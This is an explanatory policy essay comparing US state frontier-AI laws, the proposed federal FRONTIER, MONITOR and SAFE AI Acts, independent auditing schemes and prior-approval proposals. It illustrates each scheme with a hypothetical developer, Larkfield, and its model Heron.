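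Illinois added a yearly audit, beginning in 2028, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 with the support of AI companies, Governing (2026) reported. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

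| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| What a large developer publishes | Safety framework; transparency report by the time of deployment | The same | The same, plus a yearly audit report |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
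| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes, every year |

The laws overlap enough that a developer can use one document to comply with several of them. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is a template for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53. Safety frameworks began as voluntary policies, and a company could drop a commitment without legal penalty. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework now breaks the law in California, and will in New York from 2027.

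### How SB 1047 went further

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and to some expensive modifications of them.

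Before training such a model, the developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk of such harm, and required a yearly outside audit from 2026. A violation that caused injury or damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, could bring a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, and up to 30% for later violations.

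The most important difference is that SB 1047 would have prohibited unreasonable risk, and SB 53 does not. California's Attorney General could have argued under SB 1047 that 2 in 100 was too dangerous for a model like Heron, whatever Larkfield had promised. Under SB 53, he has to show that Larkfield broke its framework, left out something it had to publish or report, or misled the public. Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out large and expensive models without considering whether they were being used in high-risk settings.

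### Why none of these laws requires a permit

Even SB 1047 would have left the decision to release with the developer. It would have made some releases unlawful, but it would not have required an official to approve a model first. The laws now in force for frontier models do not require prior approval either. If Larkfield has completed its assessment and filed or published its documents, it can release Heron while the authorities are still reading them.

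New York and Illinois come closest to a licence on paper, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement only lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and neither law has the state judge the model before accepting the statement. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. The EU can restrict or recall a model, but this power doesn't require developers to get approval first. The only approval described here that must come before sale is a notified body's certificate, which applies to certain high-risk systems rather than frontier models as such.

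### Holding a company to its own standard

Critics object that a company will write a standard it can easily meet. Supporters of self-assessment reply that a published standard can be enforced. If Larkfield promises in its framework to keep successful attacks below 1 in 100 and then releases Heron at 2 in 100, California's Attorney General only has to compare the two numbers, without proving that Heron is dangerous or that anyone was hurt. He could also sue if Larkfield reported the result as 1 in 200, since the law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

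Private plaintiffs may also benefit. None of the three state laws lets them sue for a breach of a framework, but all three leave other legal claims intact. Someone injured partly because of Heron could bring an ordinary negligence case and show the jury Larkfield's own limit as evidence of what a careful developer would do. This would partly make up for the lack of a settled standard of care for AI in the courts.

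The reply works only if the promise is precise, and the American laws give companies a reason to keep it vague. A promise of "robust safeguards" is much harder to break than a limit of 1 in 100. A company can also change its promise, and SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the justification for it. The wording seems to allow Larkfield to raise its limit to 3 in 100 on 29 May, launch the public service on 1 June, and publish the new limit on 28 June. The transparency report would still have to summarise the test results, so an attentive reader might notice, but the Attorney General would have a weaker case.

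The EU is better protected against this because the Act itself requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risk, so the AI Office can object that a limit of 3 in 100 is too lax even if Larkfield has kept to it. The EU's fines are also more likely to matter to a large company. A million-dollar fine is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that meets California's $500 million threshold, and a delay of a few days could cost such a company more.

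Enforcement also requires somebody to notice the breach. California and Illinois protect employees who work on these risks if they report that their company has broken the law or is creating a serious danger to the public. Apart from such reports, outsiders depend largely on documents that the company wrote and may redact to protect trade secrets or security. Illinois's auditors will be able to read the unredacted versions, but they will judge Larkfield's safeguards against a limit that Larkfield chose.

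## The case for independent auditors and industry bodies

An auditor with a broader role than the one in Illinois could decide whether Larkfield's own limit on successful attacks was strict enough. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would give this role to independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are government-licensed private auditors.

The idea predates the bill. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments require AI companies to buy regulation from licensed private firms. The government would set the required result, such as a maximum rate for a certain type of accident. The private regulators would decide how to achieve it and compete for clients, and any that failed to achieve it could lose their licence.

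Dean Ball, co-author of the proposal to regulate AI companies instead of models, would make the arrangement voluntary. Under his *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a developer certified by a government-authorised private body gains protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Larkfield could decline certification and remain exposed to those lawsuits. The protection would remove some of the liability that Weil relies on to make developers careful, so it benefits the public only if certification prevents more harm than the threat of a lawsuit would.

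Private auditors have some practical advantages over a government agency. They can pay more than a civil-service salary, which helps them compete with developers for the same small group of researchers. They can also replace an outdated test without formally amending a regulation. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, wants a competitive market in which verifiers develop better methods to win business. An auditor also has less reason than an elected government to punish a company over a political quarrel, which Castro worried could happen if officials controlled Anthropic's releases.

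### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It puts their developers into three tiers, based on revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | None |
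| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit of compliance with the developer's own framework |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The yearly audit, plus continuing assessment by an IVO |

Suppose Larkfield had $6 billion in revenue and spent $12 billion on AI, which would put it in the top tier. A rival that spent as much but had only $40 million in revenue would be in the bottom tier, because a company must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to move up. The rival would have to publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or an auditor. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

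### How an IVO gets its licence and what it checks

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date and prescribe corrections, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Each IVO would therefore choose its own methods, as Hadfield and Clark suggest, but the government would set minimum requirements.

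The IVO assesses Larkfield's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards, including those for models that only Larkfield's staff use. It must decide whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

An example in dollars shows how hard this judgment is, though the bill doesn't require the IVO to express it that way. Suppose Heron's benefits are worth $20 billion and an attack using its help would cost $10 trillion. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, the expected cost is $10 billion and Heron passes. If the chance is 1 in 400, the expected cost is $25 billion and Heron fails. An auditor probably couldn't determine which probability is right by testing Heron's filters, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite verdicts. The standard also allows a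 more useful model to be more dangerous. If Heron's benefits were worth $1 trillion, it would pass even with a 5% chance of the same attack.

An IVO would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report to both Larkfield and the Under Secretary at least every six months. If it found that an earlier favourable verdict no longer held, it would have seven days to send an extra report. Larkfield would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each regular report within 30 days.

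But Larkfield would not need the IVO's approval to release Heron. If the IVO reports on 20 May that the filters are inadequate, Larkfield has until 3 June to describe in writing what it has done or plans to do about them. The IVO then has a week to give its opinion of the reply. Heron can still go on sale on 1 June. Larkfield could be fined up to $1 million a day for withholding records or failing to reply, but the bill sets no specific fine for rejecting the IVO's advice. The Under Secretary's regulations might make some corrections compulsory.

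These duties would also take effect slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the first suitable one was licensed. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the first suitable IVO was licensed that October, Larkfield would not need to hire one until October 2028.

### The 72-hour referral and the emergency order

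If an IVO concludes that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. Applied to Heron, the procedure could run as follows:

- **20 May.** The IVO reaches its conclusion. It has until 23 May to tell the Secretary.
- **25 May.** The Secretary issues a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. Larkfield would normally get a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too urgent.
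- **4 June.** This is Larkfield's last day to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
- **9 July.** The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or earlier if a week has passed since the decision on the hearing.
- **6 October.** If the Secretary replaced the provisional order with a final one on 8 July, the final order lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

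Larkfield couldn't challenge the order in court until it became final, except on constitutional grounds. Heron could therefore be off the market for six weeks before a judge considered the evidence. Even then, the judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Breaking the order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

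The power is broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" *risk*, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster on the scale used in California's law. On a literal reading, the disaster itself needn't be close. Heron might qualify if its help with a dangerous virus made such a disaster materially more likely. A court might adopt a narrower reading, but probably only after the first order had taken effect.

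In return, developers would gain some protection from improvised restrictions. Other federal officials, including the President, could restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. That would make it harder to repeat the June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's models.

### From the Great American AI Act to Trahan's revision

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat (reported by Roll Call on 4 June in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft was 269 pages long, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, and also covered subjects such as AI education and labour statistics. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its rules for frontier models as a separate bill,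 H.R. 9925 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

The draft would have put CAISI in charge of IVOs and authorised $100 million a year for it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed. He thinks CAISI's power to write detailed rules would make audits more meaningful than they can be in Illinois. He notes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only cursorily. A federal agency could set a minimum quality for such documents.

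However, Bullock found it unclear what would happen to a developer whose safeguards an auditor judged inadequate. The July bill partly resolves this with an emergency order, but only for the gravest cases. It also replaced CAISI with the Under Secretary and has no section authorising a budget for the whole scheme. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the office's only basis in the bill is a single line in the definitions. The Secretary of Commerce would choose the official who grants and revokes licences, so private auditors would be less insulated from politics than their supporters hope.

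The most disputed part of both texts was pre-emption, the use of federal law to override state laws. For three years, the draft would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Bullock opposed the draft because he thought this would probably cover more than the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. He would have accepted federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reports that replaced only state rules on the same subjects.

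The July bill came close to that exchange. It would override state rules on those three subjects where they concern catastrophic risk, but leave in place laws protecting children and laws that apply to businesses generally. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill was aimed at laws like those of the three states. Its wording also covers any state rule that makes certification or other approval a condition of release. The bill was narrower in scope than the draft, but it dropped the three-year limit.

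Supporters of pre-emption want to spare developers from following 50 sets of rules. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors promise a single national standard (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Opponents worry that states will be unable to compensate if the Commerce Department enforces the federal rules weakly. Bullock himself notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of concerns about AI safety. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others asked Congress to set a minimum that states could exceed. The groups also called for mandatory independent audits, but wanted the government to set the safety standards.

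On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reported. The biggest change is that the new version no longer overrides stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would still create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They consider it less prescriptive than the other two main federal proposals, the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Larkfield might then have to satisfy both an IVO and an Illinois auditor. The duplication would take some money and staff time, but Illinois could tighten its audit if the federal one proved too lenient.

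### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. The bill would also require outside evaluators, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that these evaluators could certify themselves. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model.

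| | Great American AI Act draft (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the auditors | CAISI | The Under Secretary | The auditors themselves |
| Who can block a dangerous model | Unclear | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review later | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| State laws overridden | Laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years | Laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, with no time limit | Much the same as FRONTIER, plus state orders suspending a model because of catastrophic risk |

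Commerce would have to present its own detailed case to a federal judge to block Heron under Anthropic's draft, separate from anything an evaluator had found. The judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a block would harm Larkfield, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He also thinks the draft would probably make it harder to get an order against a frontier model than it is under existing law.

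Requiring the government to go to court first protects a developer from an official with a grudge, and Anthropic had reason to want that protection after the events of June. Hashim accepts that this experience probably shaped the draft, and he praises its provisions on company security and models that escape containment. But a judge with no technical staff would have to weigh evidence about a new kind of danger, and Heron would stay on sale in the meantime unless the court issued an interim order. ARI proposes a 72-hour halt, after which the government must go to court. This would protect the developer almost as well without leaving the model available in the first few days.

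Self-certification is harder to defend. It lets Larkfield hire an evaluator that no one has vetted, and Congress would have to pass another law to change this. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the pre-emption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested future policy proposals would address some of the other problems.

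### A single industry body

If auditors compete, a developer can look for a lenient one, which it couldn't do if a single body supervised the whole industry. American brokers have such a body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that most firms selling securities to the public must join. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

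In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI body modelled on FINRA, and the Treasury has its own version of the idea. Such a body's power would depend largely on whether membership is compulsory. Expulsion from FINRA can end a broker's business because the law requires membership. If Larkfield could leave an AI body and keep selling Heron, the threat of expulsion would have little effect.

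It also matters who can overrule the body. An industry organisation can draw on its members' experts and change its rules quickly, but its largest members may write rules that suit them and burden smaller competitors. A public agency that can reject those rules, as the Securities and Exchange Commission can reject FINRA's, can limit this influence. The agency would need some expertise of its own, so an AI equivalent of FINRA would reduce the government's work but not eliminate it.

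### Auditors at work without a law

Some developers have already agreed to outside audits. In September 2026, SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord that contained four commitments but no dates. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed on 3 December to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" and form internal safety teams by the end of the month. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027.

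Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Larkfield could keep such a pledge by signing a contract on 31 December and still release Heron five months later without a completed audit. But the accord may create demand for auditors before any law does, which would ease the slow start the FRONTIER Act would otherwise face.

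Two developers have gone further by letting assessors work inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

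OpenAI followed in November with agreements, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that cover METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. An embedded assessor can see problems that a visitor would miss, such as a test that staff quietly dropped.

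An auditor's right to publish is worth less if the company can remove the evidence. In November, when METR assessed how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This may have been a good reason, but readers can't check it. Under the July FRONTIER Act, an IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, and officials could see the unredacted version and review redactions they thought excessive. A bank examiner similarly reports to a public authority that can act on the findings, whereas METR's staff at Anthropic depend on the company for continued access.

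### When the company under audit pays

The main objection to private auditors is that they depend on the companies they judge. Bullock expects Illinois's system to produce a race to the bottom by default, because developers will choose the auditors who cause them the least trouble. The competition that is supposed to improve auditing could then make it more lenient. Having few customers makes this worse. If there are only about five frontier developers and an IVO works for two of them, including Larkfield, it could lose half its business if Larkfield leaves.

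For its yearly compliance audits, the FRONTIER Act bans fees that depend on the result, as Illinois does. This prevents the most obvious kind of bribe, but an auditor still knows it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh. The Act leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary.

The threat of losing a licence is stronger. Under the July bill, the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer failed to make adequate corrections. This gives an IVO good reason to report problems in writing. Suppose keeping Larkfield as a client is worth $20 million to an IVO and its licence is worth $100 million in future fees. A lenient verdict pays only if the chance of losing the licence over it is below 20%.

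That chance could easily be lower than 20% if the government waited for disasters to expose bad audits, since disasters are rare. So the Under Secretary needs to check some audits that appear to have gone well. The bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. But it doesn't require a minimum number, and an office without an assured budget might order few.

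The bill removes another source of pressure by protecting licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms would audit Heron if one mistake could make them liable for a trillion dollars, so some protection is reasonable. But making auditors fully liable up to the limit of an insurance policy would also have kept them in business, and given them and their insurers a reason to be careful. Employees could expose a lenient audit too, but ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

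A more direct remedy is to stop developers from choosing their auditors. The government could collect a fee from each developer, assign auditors at random and pay them from the pooled fees. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this combination, along with random re-checks, on factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe is much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, so an AI auditor could more easily be lenient without anyone being able to prove it. Still, the experiment supports changing who selects and pays the auditor, which the July bill does not do.

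With so few developers, the government could also do the assessments itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that this might be faster and more independent than creating a private auditing industry. Assessors would no longer depend on developers' fees, but they would answer to politicians, and the government would have to recruit the experts. Random assignment keeps the assessors outside government and prevents developers from choosing them, but with only a handful of qualified auditors, Larkfield would soon be assigned the same ones again.

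## The case for approval by a regulator

Random assignment would make Larkfield's auditors more honest, but Larkfield could still overrule them. Sexton points out in *Check Before Launch* (2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, that neither the July FRONTIER Act nor the draft it came from requires anyone to decide before a model's release whether to block it. Supporters of prior approval would give that decision to a public authority and keep Heron off the market until the authority approved it.

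### The argument in four premises

The argument starts from the claim that some models could do catastrophic harm that nobody can undo. Money can't make up for deaths in an epidemic as it can for losses from fraud. Anderljung and colleagues argue that a model this dangerous might reach the public because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, safeguards on a widely used model are hard to make reliable, and a model can spread quickly beyond its developer's control. Sexton accepts that the catastrophes are still theoretical, but thinks the abilities that could cause them already exist, especially for cyberattacks. The argument won't persuade anyone who considers the risk negligible.

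Supporters of regulatory approval also argue that competing developers can't be relied on to delay a release for safety work. Suppose Larkfield and a rival each have a model ready that needs three more months of safety work. If both release now, each earns $3 billion. If both wait, each still earns $3 billion, because customers have no other supplier. But if only one waits, it earns $2 billion and the other earns $4 billion. Larkfield therefore earns $1 billion more by releasing now, whatever its rival does, and the rival is in the same position. So both release early, even though each would earn just as much if both waited. If both companies needed a permit that required the safety work, neither would lose revenue to the other by doing it.

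This works only for companies that answer to the same regulator, so a foreign rival could still take Larkfield's customers. Companies also sometimes hold back despite competition, as Anthropic did when it limited its preview of Mythos without a government order. But the premise requires only that the public shouldn't have to depend on such restraint. *Certified Safe* adds that a few companies collect the rewards of frontier AI while everyone shares the risks.

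The third premise is about who has the right to accept those risks. A test can show that attackers get past Heron's filters in 2 of 100 attempts, but it can't show whether that rate is tolerable. Larkfield's customers get something in return for the risk, but people who never use Heron could also die in an epidemic, and they have no say in Larkfield's decision or its auditor's. An elected government can claim to decide on their behalf. ARI and its allies, who wanted government to set the standards, also asked in their September letter for models to be examined before both internal and external use.

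Yet a government could set a limit of 1 in 100 by law and punish companies that exceeded it, without approving each model. The argument therefore needs a fourth premise, that companies should get permission before release. This is partly because a fine can't reverse a catastrophe. Requiring permission also puts the burden of proof on the company, which then has to produce evidence. In 1937 an American drug company cleared a liquid medicine for sale after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. According to *Certified Safe*, nobody tested it for toxicity until doctors reported deaths. The following year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

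Nuclear power has a similar rule. Under the traditional American procedure, a company needs one permit to build a reactor and a further licence to run it. In both industries, a product is held back until there is enough evidence that it is safe, whereas under free release it stays available while critics gather evidence against it. This is the main argument for prior approval, but it only works if some evidence would satisfy a reasonable official. If no test could show that Heron was safe enough, the regulator would have to refuse every model or approve some without adequate evidence.

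### From an FDA for algorithms to OpenAI's blueprint

Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, made an early version of the proposal in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He thought criminal law and lawsuits would cope badly with complex algorithms, and wanted a federal agency that would classify algorithms by their design, complexity and potential for harm. The agency could keep the dangerous ones off the market until trials had shown they were safe and effective. It could also require disclosures and restrict how people used an algorithm after approval.

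Tutt's agency could have covered many kinds of algorithms, but the proposals of 2023 mostly concentrated on the largest general-purpose models. In May, Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. In July, Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious and treated licences as only one option. They thought voluntary measures would probably not be enough without government involvement, but warned against both overregulating and moving too slowly.

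Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that September. Under it, an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and of AI for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to test models before deployment, manage risks and report incidents.

Their 2025 bill would require less at first. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would use the results to write a plan for permanent oversight. This plan must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, according to the text on congress.wiki. Congress would thus learn from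 compulsory tests before deciding what to require for a licence. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

OpenAI has since moved away from licensing. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. According to CSIS, the federal government also grew more worried about overregulation over the same period and opposed state laws on frontier AI.

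OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 partly returns to the company's earlier position. It proposes a stronger CAISI, assessments by private organisations, a gate for frontier releases, federal rules that override state ones, and liability for severe harm without a blanket exemption. The Institute for Security and Technology comments that the gate would have real force only once CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release, and that the blueprint offers only a single principle on liability. In early December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to keep people in control of the future, according to Hashim and colleagues. This is compatible with support for a licence but isn't a request for one.

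In a memo of August 2026, Sexton argues that the government already decides which models may be released, through export orders and personal contacts. In his account, the order against Anthropic's Fable followed another company's report that it had got around the model's safeguards, rather than a systematic comparison with other models. He thinks a statute would be fairer to developers and safer for the public.

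The memo sets eight criteria for a system of review. The system should be compulsory, assess the whole question of whether a model is safe to release, and continue during development and after release. It should give defenders of critical infrastructure early access, make its decisions temporary and reversible where possible, and explain them publicly. It should also avoid deterring competitors and use classified as well as public information. Some of these criteria can conflict. An official who refuses to approve Heron because of a secret intelligence report can't fully explain the refusal to the public, and a regulator can't reverse its approval of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

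Sexton also says that the aim isn't to give the government a standing veto, but he wants a model that fails the review to stay off the market, so somebody must hold a veto. He is undecided between licensed private auditors and CAISI, which could use classified information more easily but might be slow and open to White House interference. Either way, he wants CAISI's budget to rise from $15 million to at least $100 million a year. If CAISI reviewed 20 frontier models a year and did nothing else, it could spend $750,000 on each with its present budget and $5 million with a budget of $100 million.

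### How an approval process could work

Under the aviation-style procedure in *Certified Safe*, the regulator would be involved from before training until long after release. For Heron, the process could run as follows:

1. **Before training.** On 1 October, Larkfield applies for a Training Authorization. It describes the model, the training schedule and the abilities it expects Heron to gain along the way. The regulator checks the agreed safety and security measures, then lets training start.
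2. **During training.** Larkfield compares Heron's abilities with the forecast at intervals, while the regulator monitors the run. Together they draw up a Certification Basis, a list of the requirements that Heron must meet, and a plan of experiments for each one. One requirement might be that attackers get past the filters in no more than 1 of 100 attempts.
3. **After training.** Larkfield finishes on 1 March and carries out the experiments. The regulator verifies the results and compares them with the list.
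4. **Release and afterwards.** If Heron passes, the regulator issues a deployment card that states how Larkfield may offer it, along with instructions for keeping it safe. Larkfield must go on following both.

Under this plan, Larkfield and the regulator would have settled the limit of 1 in 100 before either knew that Heron would score 2 in 100, so neither could adjust the limit to get the result it wanted. But a list written in January might omit an ability that nobody noticed until late March. Aviation officials can impose special conditions when an aircraft has a novel feature that the ordinary rules don't cover, and an AI regulator would need a similar power. If the regulator used it, Larkfield would face a new requirement shortly before its planned release.

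The basic ground for refusing Heron is that it fails a requirement on the list. American drug law shows how legislators could define the grounds more fully. The FDA can refuse a drug if tests show that it is dangerous or fail to show that it is safe, if the factory's controls are inadequate, or if the label would mislead. The equivalents for Heron could be test results that show it is dangerous, missing evidence of safety, poor protection of the weights, and a false description of what the safeguards do.

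A drug company that disagrees with a refusal can ask for a hearing and then appeal to a federal court, which accepts the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. Such an appeal protects Larkfield from an official who ignores the evidence or refuses on a ground that isn't in the law. It protects Larkfield less from delay, because if the appeal took a year, Larkfield might win the right to sell a model that its competitors had already overtaken.

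*Certified Safe* lists five obstacles to the approval system it proposes. Developers might use an unapproved model internally. The regulator must write a complete list of requirements, and somebody must devise reliable experiments to test each one. A compute threshold may cover many harmless models, and the process may burden American companies too heavily. Spending more on inspectors would help least with the requirements and the experiments, because they depend on knowledge that perhaps nobody has yet. The paper therefore urges agencies, companies and researchers to improve evaluations, and policymakers to start defining when a model is ready for deployment, so that approval can work in future. It gives more support to preparing for a licensing system than to introducing one immediately.

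### The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the Senate draft

The MONITOR Act would make approval compulsory. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it in Congress on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. In September, Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that lawmakers had let technology companies regulate themselves on social media and should not repeat the mistake. He favoured putting truly independent monitors inside AI companies, and wanted legislation so that the requirement would apply to every company.

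Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Maloy wants companies to show that they have "done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

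Senate negotiators were working on a third text in September, which Stan described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The text would legally require AI companies to take reasonable precautions (a duty of care) and would let the government block unsafe models.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | September Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it asks of a developer | Get approval before release | Meet safety standards set by the government | Fulfil a duty of care |
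| How the government could stop a model | By withholding approval | By an order from the Commerce Secretary | By using a power to block unsafe models |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Overridden, along with other state AI laws |

MONITOR and SAFE also differ over who does the testing. MONITOR relies on independent verification organisations, as the FRONTIER Act does. Hashim and colleagues report that SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external use. Under MONITOR, Larkfield's auditor could therefore find the weakness in Heron's filters, but the release would still need an approval that the auditor's opinion alone doesn't provide. Under SAFE, the people who found the weakness would be government evaluators.

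Hashim and colleagues call only MONITOR a "licensing regime", but they judge SAFE to be stronger, partly because it covers more than the decision to release a model. Under SAFE, CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, or limit the computing and other inputs used to develop them. It could also require a set level of human oversight, and so could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties, so the draft doesn't replace lawsuits with government review.

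SAFE's weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would be able to issue emergency orders almost immediately. If it became law on 1 February 2027, the standards and routine tests would begin in August 2028. A model as dangerous as Heron could go on sale in June 2027, and the Secretary could stop it only by treating it as an emergency. The delay gives the government time to hire evaluators and write standards, both of which an approval system needs. But for more than a year, the government would have the power to stop a model without most of the standards and tests for deciding when to use that power.

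A duty of care is the most flexible of the three standards and the least certain. Larkfield could take precautions that suited Heron without waiting for a government rule, but it might not learn that they were unreasonable until an official or a court said so. The duty alone wouldn't require Larkfield to get permission before release.

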